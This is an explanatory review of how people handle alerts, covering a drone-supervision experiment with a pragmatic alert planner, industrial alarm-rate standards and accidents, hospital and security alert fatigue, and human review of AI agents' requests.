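A person who hears "battery low" while supervising four drones must work out which battery the alert refers to, which the pilots in the simulator experiments didn't have to do. In 2026, Das and colleagues published the first test of whether people can do this while new problems keep arriving. They compared the d-RSA planner, which had previously alerted only simulated users, with a voice that names every problem in full. People caught more problems with the planner, but the alert schedules suggest that most of this gain came from which problems the planner announced, and less from its shorter wording.

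### Briefings and voices

Das and colleagues recruited 120 people online and kept 114 after removing poor-quality data. These participants came from 25 countries, were aged 18 to 66 and spent about 40 minutes on the study. Each supervised the four drones and 24 readings described at the start, through 20 scenes in random order. The planner chose the alerts for 58 participants, and the other 56 heard the baseline voice. Participants did not know that a second voice existed.

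A briefing before each scene told participants about some of the coming problems. In ten scenes it covered 26 of the 35 problems, and in the other ten it covered 10 of 35. Participants then marked each reading on a grid "no", "maybe" or "yes" to show whether they expected it to become critical. According to these marks, they remembered the briefing 88% of the time when it was long and 94% of the time when it was short. After the scene they filled in the same grid from memory and said whether the assistant had helped, without ever seeing a score.

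The baseline worked through the problems in order and beeped when too little time remained for another full alert. Both voices followed a fixed schedule for each scene, so neither responded to what a participant had already clicked.

### One scene as each group heard it

In one of the scenes with a short briefing, participants knew in advance only about drone 3's battery.

| Seconds | Problem that begins | Planner group hears | Baseline group hears |
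|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drone 1 in a no-fly zone | "drone 1" | "drone 1, no-fly zone" |
| 2.25 | Drone 3 battery (briefed), drone 3 distance | | |
| 4.5 | Drone 4 battery | "battery" | |
| 6.75 | | | "drone 3, battery" |
| 9 | | "drone 3, distance" | |
| 13.5 | | | a beep |
| 15.75 | *Scene ends* | | |

*Alerts shortened to the words that identify the problem.*

The planner's three alerts cover all four problems, because "battery" applies to both low batteries. After hearing "Drone 1", participants still have six readings to check, and the briefing doesn't indicate which one is the problem. The baseline names two problems, one of which participants already expected. They have to find the other two, drone 3's distance and drone 4's battery, themselves, with at most a beep near the end.

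The rules of the experiment made the baseline's shortage of time worse. The recording of a full alert lasts about 2.8 seconds but blocks the channel for 6.75, leaving almost four seconds of silence. A short alert lasts 1.7 seconds and blocks the channel for 4.5. Without the silences, the baseline could have named all four problems in this scene within 11.4 seconds. At the average recording lengths, it could have named every problem in full before the scene ended in all 20 scenes.

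Some silence is probably useful because people need time to find and click a reading, but the experiment did not test how much time they need. Its results show how well the planner does when only two full alerts fit in each scene. The planner's advantage might shrink with a faster voice.

### How many problems people caught

| Problems caught | Planner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
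| Scenes with a short briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Scenes with a long briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems that began late in a scene | 89.5% | 47.3% |

The overall difference of 7.3 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The planner group also distinguished critical readings from harmless ones better, so they were not just clicking more often. Das and colleagues also compared the groups problem by problem. The average difference was almost the same but less certain (p = 0.041), because the planner helped much more with some problems than others.

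The planner's benefit was clear only after short briefings, when the typical participant clicked on a problem about half a second sooner with it. After long briefings, the differences in detection and speed could both be due to chance.

The difference is largest for late problems, but it comes from only six of the 70 problems, those that began in the fourth or fifth interval. The baseline had no time left to raise any of them, while the planner raised five. More than 50 people in each group saw each of these problems, so the difference is reliable for those six. Its size for other late problems is much less certain.

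### Better choices or shorter wording

The planner changed the selection, timing and wording of alerts together, so the results alone cannot separate their effects. However, the published schedules give some idea of how much each contributed.

The briefings left out 34 problems. The planner announced 32 of these and the baseline 13. A much simpler rule would be to announce only the problems the briefing left out, always in full and in the order they begin. Under the same time limits, that rule would have announced 29. Short wording therefore accounts for only three of the 19 additional problems the planner announced, although it also left time to remind people of some problems they already expected.

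The results fit this explanation. In seven of the ten scenes with a short briefing, the planner used no short spoken alerts. Both voices gave two full alerts in each of these scenes, but the baseline used one of its alerts on a problem from the briefing and the planner did not. The planner used most of its short alerts (15 of 21) after long briefings, where it gave no clear benefit.

Many baseline alerts were also redundant. Of these alerts, 24.5% named a problem that the participant had already clicked, compared with 6.2% of the planner's full alerts. A designer who knows which problems operators have already dealt with could skip alerts about them without shortening any messages. Testing this simpler rule against the planner would show whether the planner's extra calculation is worthwhile.

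### What people did with a short alert

After a short alert, people's first click was correct 92.7% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the meanings that fit the alert's words, they would have been correct 29.0% of the time.

The inference was easier than this comparison suggests, because the numbers were on the screen. Of the planner's 21 short alerts, 17 matched only one critical reading. A person who heard "battery" could therefore check four numbers and find the low one without remembering anything from the briefing.

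Das and colleagues provide better evidence that people used what they already knew. Among the readings that fitted an alert, each step up in expectation, from "no" to "maybe" or from "maybe" to "yes", multiplied the odds that a person clicked on that reading first by 1.58. This effect remained after the researchers accounted for the number on display. If two batteries looked equally low and a person had marked one "yes" and the other "no", this estimate implies that they would click on the "yes" battery first about 71% of the time.

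Measured from the start of the alert, people reached a correct reading 520 milliseconds sooner with a short alert than with a full one. They took 620 milliseconds longer after the end of a short alert than after the end of a full one, because they had to work out what it referred to, but the short alert took 1,148 milliseconds less to speak. People responded to about three in ten alerts of both kinds before the voice had finished. In those cases, they clicked 1.1 seconds after the start of a short alert and 2.4 seconds after the start of a full one.

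Some of the 520 milliseconds may be due to people responding faster to problems they expect, rather than to the wording of the alerts. The planner used full alerts mainly for unexpected problems. Of its 28 full alerts, 26 named a problem that was missing from the briefing, while 18 of its 21 short alerts fitted at least one problem that the briefing had covered. People also answered the baseline's full alerts faster than the planner's, but this difference disappeared once Das and colleagues accounted for whether the briefing had covered the problem. Their preregistered analysis of response speed, which they specified before collecting the data, found no reliable difference between the planner's short and full alerts (p = 0.10). A fair comparison would use both short and full alerts to announce the same expected problem.

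Short alerts also reduced accuracy by more than the main figures suggest. By the end of a scene, people had resolved 95.3% of short alerts and 97.9% of full ones. But an alert counted as resolved if they clicked on any critical reading that fitted it, so "battery" needed only one click even when two batteries were low. Counting each problem separately gives a larger gap. People caught 97.3% of the problems that the planner named in full, and 88.8% of those covered by a short alert that fitted only one critical reading. If that difference came from the wording alone, an operator would miss about one more problem in every 12 with short alerts. For a failed rotor, a designer might reasonably prefer the full alert despite the extra second it takes.

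### Two low batteries and one word

After a short alert that fit two critical readings, people caught both problems 70% of the time and 1.65 of the two on average. This means they must have caught exactly one about 25% of the time and neither about 5% of the time.

This counts against a strict winner-take-all account, in which a listener's attention stays on one reading, because such a listener would have caught one problem and missed the other. If each person had an independent 82% chance of catching each problem, 68% would catch both, 29% would catch one and 3% would catch neither, which is close to the results. Catching one problem therefore did not noticeably reduce the chance of catching the other. Differences between people could hide some competition for attention between the problems, though, because an attentive person tends to catch both and an inattentive person tends to catch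 neither.

However, people had plenty of time to attend to the readings one after the other. Only three of the planner's alerts matched two critical readings, and between 4.5 and about 16 seconds of the scene remained when those alerts began. An operator who gives full attention to one battery, clicks on it and then moves to the next would produce the same clicks as one who takes in both at once. Das and colleagues also kept alerts about problems that people had already clicked, so the alerts did not necessarily prompt every catch.

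Recording eye movements would help, but it might not settle the question, because attention can move while the eyes stay still. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential sampling of visual objects during sustained attention*, describe recent evidence that attention alternates between objects instead of staying on one. *The whole is faster than its parts* contrasts this idea of a single "blinking spotlight" with the view that people can attend to several places at once. It cites experiments in support of the second view that flashed items too briefly for people to switch between them and still found better processing in several places.

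People also caught a smaller share of the problems when an alert covered more of them.

| Critical readings that fit the alert | Planner alerts of this kind | Share of problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| One, named in full | 28 | 97.3% |
| One, short alert | 17 | 88.8% |
| Two, short alert | 3 | 82.4% |
| Three, short alert | 1 | 72.7% |

Either limited attention or limited time could explain the decline. The last row also depends on a single alert, "drone 3", in a scene where another problem arrived later. The decline is much milder than we would expect if people had a fixed amount of attention and only one chance to use it. The graded d-RSA listener gives three equally likely readings a weight of one third each, but people caught nearly three quarters of them. They presumably kept looking after the alert ended.

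If people have several seconds, it may not matter for scheduling alerts whether they share attention or switch it quickly. Under conditions like these, a planner could assume that a one-word alert will lead people to both low batteries about 70% of the time, but it should not rely on that figure when another alert follows immediately.

### Where people differed from the model

Based on the 2025 simulations, Das and colleagues predicted before collecting the data that prior awareness would help people more when they worked with the planner. Instead, it helped more with the baseline. People using the baseline caught 7.9 percentage points more problems after a long briefing than after a short one, while briefing length made almost no difference with the planner.

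One possible reason, based on the schedules, is that short briefings left more problems for the planner to cover. After short briefings, the baseline schedule left 15 of 35 problems with neither a briefing nor an alert, and the planner's schedule left two. After long briefings, the numbers were six and zero. Well-informed people may also need less help than the model assumes. The simulated user learns almost nothing without an alert, but a real person who expects trouble with drone 3's battery can check it unprompted.

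The size of the reversal is uncertain because each scene always had the same briefing, so the comparison is between two sets of ten scenes that also differed in other ways. The statistical model for detection allowed some scenes to be harder than others, but did not allow the planner's benefit to vary from scene to scene. The very small p-value (about 0.00001) therefore probably overstates how well the reversal would hold in new scenes.

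In an exploratory analysis, Das and colleagues also tested whether the model's listener resembled real people. It matched the planner group better than a literal listener that ignores prior knowledge, but not reliably better than a listener whose beliefs never change during the scene (p = 0.52). The planner can therefore be useful even if it is wrong about how alerts change beliefs, and its success is not evidence for its graded attention rule.

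The beliefs people reported after each scene were no more accurate with the planner. Das and colleagues scored them by squared error, which averaged 0.02 points lower with the planner (95% interval from 0.09 lower to 0.05 higher). One participant explained, "I was not committing things to memory".

The planner also had the contents of the briefings, an advantage it would not have in a real control room. Participants remembered the briefings most of the time, so the planner's estimate of their knowledge was usually right. A working system would have to infer what operators know from clicks, eye movements or earlier messages, and the experiment did not include a condition in which that estimate was wrong.

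Das and colleagues did not vary cognitive load. The nearest comparison is between scenes with three problems and scenes with four. The odds of catching a problem were about 37% lower with four, but those scenes also differed in other ways, and adding a fourth problem is not the same as adding a second task. The experiment therefore can't show whether load makes attention winner-take-all, or whether busy people can still work out what short alerts mean.

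### Whether people fill in the gaps for a machine

Earlier studies gave reasons to doubt that people would complete a machine's messages. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, had 40 people play a game much like the earlier one with the blue square. For example, the message "red" fitted a red square and a red circle, but only the circle had a word of its own, so a helpful sender probably meant the square. The players divided 100 points among the objects to show how likely the sender was to mean each one.

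Players who believed the messages came from ChatGPT gave the intended object 60 points on average. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which other players gave it an average of 71 points when they believed the sender was an adult and 57 when they believed the sender was a four-year-old. Guessing between the two red objects would give 50. Yet when asked directly, the ChatGPT group rated ChatGPT's ability to reason about the best message at 4.05 out of 5.

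One explanation is that people thought ChatGPT could choose helpful messages but did not expect it to make the effort. Another is that some players had not worked out the puzzle until the researchers explained it, just before asking for the rating. Mayn and colleagues also point out that players were only told that ChatGPT had written the messages, which may have felt too indirect to count as cooperation. They cite an experiment by Peña and colleagues in which speakers took less account of a computer's viewpoint than of a person's. That difference disappeared when the researchers presented the computer as a partner with a shared goal.

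People's expectations of computers also seem to have changed. In *Listeners invest in an assumed other's perspective despite cognitive cost* (Duran, Dale and Kreuz, 2011), people heard requests such as "give me the folder on the right" from a partner who sometimes sat opposite them. More people used the partner's right instead of their own when they believed the partner was a computer. *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication* (Loy and Demberg, 2023) found the reverse. In one of its experiments, 88 of 146 people consistently used their own viewpoint with a modern-looking computer, compared with 53 of 138 with an old-fashioned one. Loy and Demberg suggest that people now expect capable machines to adapt to them. An operator who expects this may assume that a short alert is tailored to what they know, and the planner needs operators to make that assumption.

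Das and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of the ChatGPT study to the setting. A fictional "Mission Control" gave the participant and the assistant the same briefing and presented them as partners, so participants knew what the assistant knew. Participants did not rate the planner as more competent or trustworthy than the baseline, so people may not need an especially high opinion of a machine to understand its short messages.

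The two tasks also require different reasoning. To interpret "red" correctly, players have to consider the other messages the sender could have chosen, whereas an operator who hears "battery" only has to combine the word with the briefing or the numbers on the screen. The drone experiment therefore shows that people will complete a machine's message when the missing part is in front of them or in recent memory, but it offers little evidence that they would draw conclusions from the machine's choice of words.

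People did not seem to resent the extra work. They rated the planner helpful in 92.9% of scenes and the baseline in 83.8%, and the baseline's ratings declined over the session while the planner's held steady. They reported no more mental demand or frustration with the planner, though the study was too small to exclude a modest difference. Opinions on the short wording varied. One person "enjoyed providing answers myself", while another felt that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down". Each participant heard only the planner or the baseline, so these ratings don't show which one people would choose after trying both. No group heard the same short alerts from a human colleague, so people might have understood them even better from a person.

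## Records from control rooms, hospitals, security teams and software agents

Participants in the drone experiment spent about 40 minutes on the study, but a refinery operator may hear the same alarms for years and learn which ones usually mean nothing. Records from systems in use therefore include a kind of missed alert that short experiments mostly leave out, in which the operator hears the alarm, understands it and ignores it. The alarm may have been false too often, or it may repeat something the operator already knows, in which case ignoring it is often sensible. Most records don't show which of these happened, or whether the operator was too busy to notice the alarm.

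### Two plant explosions

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes what followed. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut. When the vessel filled, the liquid flowed through the pressure relief system into a flare line that could not handle it. A pipe failed, and about five hours after the trouble began, 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

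HSE lists having too many alarms as one of several failures, because it made the operators' response less effective. The control system also showed the outlet valve as open when it was shut, and the displays gave no overview of the process. Someone had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

Nobody can tell from this one accident how much the alarms contributed, since the plant never went through the same storm with fewer of them. Even an operator with time to read every alarm would have seen an open valve on the screen. Fewer alarms might have left more time to work out that the screen was wrong, but that is a guess. The record is also selective, because investigators examine alarms closely after an explosion but don't write such reports on plants that have just as many alarms and no explosion.

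HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes a case in which distrust probably mattered more. A gas plant in Australia exploded in September 1998, killing two people, injuring eight and leaving Melbourne without gas for two weeks. Investigators found that the operators routinely ignored alarms. The operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident, at a rate of 12 a minute.

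The daily figure is between two and three alarms every ten minutes, about average for the control rooms described below. Unless the alarms came in bursts, their number is therefore a poor explanation for why operators ignored them on an ordinary day. More likely, the operators had learned that most alarms needed no action. But during the incident, an alarm came every five seconds for nearly 12 hours, which is more than anyone could deal with, however much they trusted the system.

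### How many alarms the standards allow

Process plants usually work to limits set by two documents. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the International Society of Automation followed with a standard, ISA-18.2, ten years later. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) sets out how EEMUA 191 rates the number of alarms per operator differently for steady running and for the ten minutes after a major upset.

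| Alarms in ten minutes | As an average in steady running | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
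| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive |

*Ratings in EEMUA 191. Reising and Montgomery's team added the two "possibly" ratings, for ranges that the guide leaves unrated.*

ISA-18.2 sets much the same targets. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, lists them as an average of about one alarm per ten minutes, no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes, and less than 1% of the time in an alarm flood.

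A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* applies this rule to successive ten-minute intervals. If an operator gets 3, 14, 8, 6, 12 and 4 alarms in six intervals, the flood lasts for the middle four, or 40 minutes, although only two of them had more than ten alarms. The lower threshold for ending a flood makes sense because the operator may still be working through a backlog. The target of keeping floods to 1% of the time still allows about seven hours of them in a 30-day month.

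Averages can hide alarm floods. In an example from Chemical Engineering, a console averages 16.5 alarms an hour, just under the 18 at which the plant should take action, yet the operator still has long periods with far too many. The limits also count every alarm equally, though EEMUA 191 warns that even fewer than ten alarms after an upset can be difficult if several require a complex response.

### Where the limits came from

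The limits came from judgment rather than experiments. David Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, said in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA's targets generally rested on consensus estimates, and that ISA-18.2 essentially reused them. If so, the agreement between the two documents is not independent evidence for either. The IChemE Safety Centre justifies one alarm per ten minutes by saying it expects an operator to need about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover, but it gives no data.

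In 2004, after EEMUA had published the upset limit, Reising and two co-workers looked for a basis for it. They watched videos of operators handling upsets in realistic simulator training, timed each kind of behaviour, and estimated that an average alarm took 49 seconds. Earlier workload research suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the available time. Each alarm therefore needs about 61 seconds (49 / 0.8), which allows about ten alarms in ten minutes.

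This result closely matches the guideline, but it depends almost entirely on the 49-second figure, which reflects the alarms and displays those operators had. A better display that halved this time would double the limit.

### At 20 or 30 alarms in ten minutes

Strobhar's research consortium, whose members include oil companies and control-system suppliers, paid for two experiments at Louisiana State University. In the first, more than 30 students ran a pipeline simulator in ten-minute sessions with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms. Response times were the same up to ten alarms and significantly longer at 20. With 20 alarms, the students did about 40% better when the screen grouped alarms by priority instead of listing them by time. The journal article on the experiment, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control* (2015), recommends the grouped display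 and no more than one alarm a minute.

In the second experiment, reported in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators worked through one-hour runs with 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes. Response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, by Strobhar and the university's Craig Harvey in *Chemical Processing*, gives the average as 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when alarms began to queue.

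The queue forms because alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. With 30 alarms in ten minutes, one arrives every 20 seconds. An operator who handles them one at a time and spends 26 seconds on each would finish about 138 of the 180 alarms in an hour, leaving 42 waiting. With 15 alarms in ten minutes, the same operator would be busy for 19 of every 40 seconds.

The professionals handled the overload sensibly by spending less time on low-priority alarms, which let them keep up with the high- and medium-priority ones. Over an hour, this looks more like graded allocation than winner-take-all, although each operator may still have dealt with one alarm at a time. An alarm left waiting during a flood may therefore be one the operator chose to postpone.

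Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the published limits are conservative. That may be right for upsets, but the experiments tested only people with no other duties, as both authors point out. The professionals' alarms were also easier than the students' in one respect, because only 5% were high-priority. Even at the highest rate, the professionals got one or two high-priority alarms in ten minutes, while the students got about three when they had ten alarms in all. Experience mattered too, because when the professionals repeated part of the students' test, they did about as well as the students when there were ten alarms but were about twice as fast when there were 20.

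During steady running, EEMUA considers an average of ten alarms in ten minutes very likely unacceptable. Strobhar thought the students' results contradicted this, but the students kept up that pace for ten minutes, and an operator would have to keep it up for a whole shift. According to Chemical Engineering, people can possibly manage ten for short periods if the alarms are simple.

Most of the disagreement about the alarm limit during upsets stems from how long an alarm takes to handle. An operator who is to be busy no more than 80% of the time can handle 25 alarms in ten minutes if each takes 19 seconds, but only ten if each takes 49 seconds. A plant that wants to set its own limit should therefore time its operators.

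Another experiment helps show whether irrelevant alarms do harm by their number or by diluting the important ones. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton varied the share of alarms that people had to detect (2%, 6% or 10%) and the pace (one alarm every 1, 4 or 8 seconds). Only the pace affected detection, which suggests that irrelevant alarms do harm mainly by making alarms arrive faster. However, the participants had been asked to look for the important alarms and had no long history of useless ones, so the result provides little evidence about distrust.

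### Alarm logs from 37 consoles

Reising and Montgomery collected logs from 37 consoles at companies in a consortium that studies abnormal situations in plants. Most of the consoles were in North America, and one operator normally ran each. They averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, compared with about five in an earlier HSE survey, and roughly a third met the target of less than one.

During upsets, however, only two consoles stayed at or below 20 alarms in every ten-minute period, and 24 had at least one period with more than 100. According to Chemical Engineering, peaks above 250 alarms in ten minutes are common at poorly performing plants, or more than one every 2.4 seconds.

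The true alarm rates are probably worse, because the companies acknowledged that their better consoles were over-represented, as data from those were easier to get. The logs also didn't mark when upsets happened, so the two best consoles may just have had a quiet month. Reising and Montgomery looked for features that would explain the average rates, such as the number of valves and how often staff reviewed the most frequent alarms. Their best combination accounted for just over half of the variation, and they concluded that there was no "silver bullet". But they chose it from many possible combinations of 14 features using only 37 consoles, so it would probably explain less of the variation among new consoles.

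The main weakness of these logs for studying why people miss alarms is that they record what the system sent but not what the operator did. One fault can also set off several alarms. According to Chemical Engineering, a pump that stops unexpectedly can set off one alarm for the pump, another for low flow and a third for low pressure. An operator who restarts the pump and ignores the other two alarms has missed nothing, but a simple count would record two of the three as ignored. A chattering alarm, which switches on and off repeatedly because its limit is badly set, causes the same problem. Researchers would have to group alarms by their underlying fault before calculating a miss rate from such logs.

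A system with information about the pump could do this grouping itself and send a single alert. Plants usually start with something simpler. The IChemE Safety Centre advises them to first fix the "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. Its target is for the ten most frequent alarms to make up less than 1% of the total, and it rates anything above 5% as poor. It also warns that operators who get too many alarms in steady running will stop believing them and get into the habit of ignoring them. This is plausible and fits the Australian case, but the guidance doesn't include measurements of how quickly the habit forms.

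### Bedside alarms that are nearly always wrong

False alarms are far more common in hospitals. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), a paper on cyber-defence in submarines, cites studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and a figure of up to 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care. At that rate, each bed produces an alarm about every four minutes. A nurse with two such beds would hear almost five in ten minutes, close to the point where EEMUA 191 would call the load likely over-demanding. Load and distrust could each plausibly explain a missed alarm on such a ward.

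Nurses can reasonably ignore some of these alarms. Horvitz and colleagues weighed delay against interruption to decide when to send an alert, and a nurse can do the same to decide when to answer one. If 15% of alarms are real, responding is worthwhile when a missed event is at least seven times as bad as a wasted trip to the bed. If 0.6% are real, it has to be at least 167 times as bad. Missing a possible cardiac arrest is easily that bad, but missing a loose sensor is not. Nurses who can tell the two alarms apart by sound can safely ignore the sensor and run to the arrest. If the alarms sound alike, nurses who are used to ignoring the sensor may also ignore the arrest.

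The percentages may also combine alarms where the reading was wrong with alarms where the reading was right but needed no action. Different definitions of an invalid alarm may partly explain the wide range.

Conklin and colleagues cite two further hospital studies, from 2014 and 2015, as evidence that false alarms slow the response to real ones. Distrust could explain the slower responses, but so could workload, because a nurse who has had many false alarms has also spent more time dealing with them. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare equally busy nurses who get different proportions of false alarms. They could test the effect of repetition by comparing responses to the first and tenth alarms of the same kind for the same patient.

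Questionnaires can't easily separate these causes either. If nurses who report more alarm fatigue also report more mistakes, the cause may be the alarms, short staffing or lack of sleep. Some people also judge themselves more harshly, and they would score high on both.

### Security alerts that nobody opens

Teams that monitor computer networks for attacks have a similar problem on a larger scale. Conklin and colleagues cite 2023 figures from Vectra AI, which sells security software. By its count, a team gets an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot act on 67% of them, and reports that 83% are false.

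If these numbers are accurate, volume is probably only part of the problem. A team that acts on a third of its alerts handles about 1,480 a day, while only about 760 of the alerts it receives each day are real. It would have time for every real alert if it could recognise them in advance. If it picked alerts at random, it would handle about 250 real ones and miss about 510. Better selection could therefore help a great deal, even without extra staff.

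The 83% figure is weak because it comes from a company with products to sell and is partly an estimate, since a team can't know how many of the alerts it never opened were false. Conklin and colleagues also cite research finding that analysts learn to ignore types of alert that ordinary local activity explains. If a nightly backup sets off a warning about large data transfers, ignoring that warning is sensible, but an analyst who does so could miss a thief copying the data at the same hour.

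### Filtering alerts by how busy a submarine is

Conklin and colleagues propose a system for a submarine technician who monitors the security of nearly a thousand networked devices. In their scenario, the list of alerts shows a detected intrusion next to out-of-date printer software. The technician can fix some problems, but others have to wait for a depot, and some alerts never clear because of how the equipment was installed. The technician is also supposed to check an AI program's step-by-step reasoning about suspicious events.

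The proposed system would estimate the crew's workload from data the boat already records, without attaching sensors to anyone. Workload would count as high if, for example, the crew was tracking more than 15 other vessels or the boat had made three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. The system would also estimate exposure, the likelihood that an attack could be coming in over the boat's open communication links. The threshold for showing low-value alerts would rise when workload was high and fall when exposure was high. The system would then handle each suspicious event itself, ask the technician to check the riskiest step or the whole chain of reasoning, or send the event to specialists on shore.

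The paper reports no measurements, either from sailors or from recorded data, and Conklin and colleagues call their central claim "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". To test it, researchers would have to check whether people make more mistakes in reviewing the program's reasoning when the boat's data indicate high load, and whether these data predict mistakes better than the program's own uncertainty does.

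Even an accurate estimate of workload would address only part of the problem. The technician in the scenario ignores the display because so much of it is useless, and would presumably keep ignoring it on a quiet watch. The proposed program would also hide some alerts as noise, which might help. Removing the alerts that nobody on board can act on might help too, and it doesn't require estimating anyone's workload.

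The scenario also doesn't fully support the claim by Conklin and colleagues that the same conditions keep a crew busy and cut it off from help on shore. The claim holds for a boat moving through crowded waters under radio silence. But by their own rules, a boat running deep has a low load, and it cannot reach the shore at all.

They warn that, because their design has the program handle more by itself whenever the technician is busy, the technician may get used to approving whatever it suggests. They therefore want the program to keep every hidden item for later inspection and to send some items for human review however busy the technician is.

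### People who supervise several software agents

The same habit could form in offices. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. They also cite usage data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which show people running several agents at once, following each in its own thread and stepping in to clarify, review or correct. In one of their illustrations, two agents have stopped work and are waiting for the same person. One is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day, while the other asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

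People have already started to ration their attention in response. An internal study at Anthropic describes employees who deal with competing requests from agents and build tools to triage them. When staffing is tight, OpenTable, the restaurant booking company, can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service software agents pass a case to a person. This is a working system similar to the submarine proposal, but it adjusts to the number of staff available rather than to how busy each person is.

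These accounts show that operators triage alerts, but not how well they do it. The rate at which people approve an agent's requests would be hard to interpret. A developer who approves 95 requests out of 100 may have read them all and found five bad ones, or may have approved nearly everything unread. If only one request in 100 is harmful, someone who approves all of them without looking is right 99% of the time. The useful measure is the share of harmful requests that people catch. To measure it, a company would have to plant harmless imitations of such requests and see whether people stop them.

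A rise in approvals with experience would be just as ambiguous. The twentieth request to run the same test needs little scrutiny, and a developer who approves it quickly may have learned what is safe. Comparing approval times for different kinds of request would help. Experienced people who approve routine tests instantly but still pause before a deletion are choosing where to look. If they approve the deletion just as quickly, they have probably stopped reading the requests.
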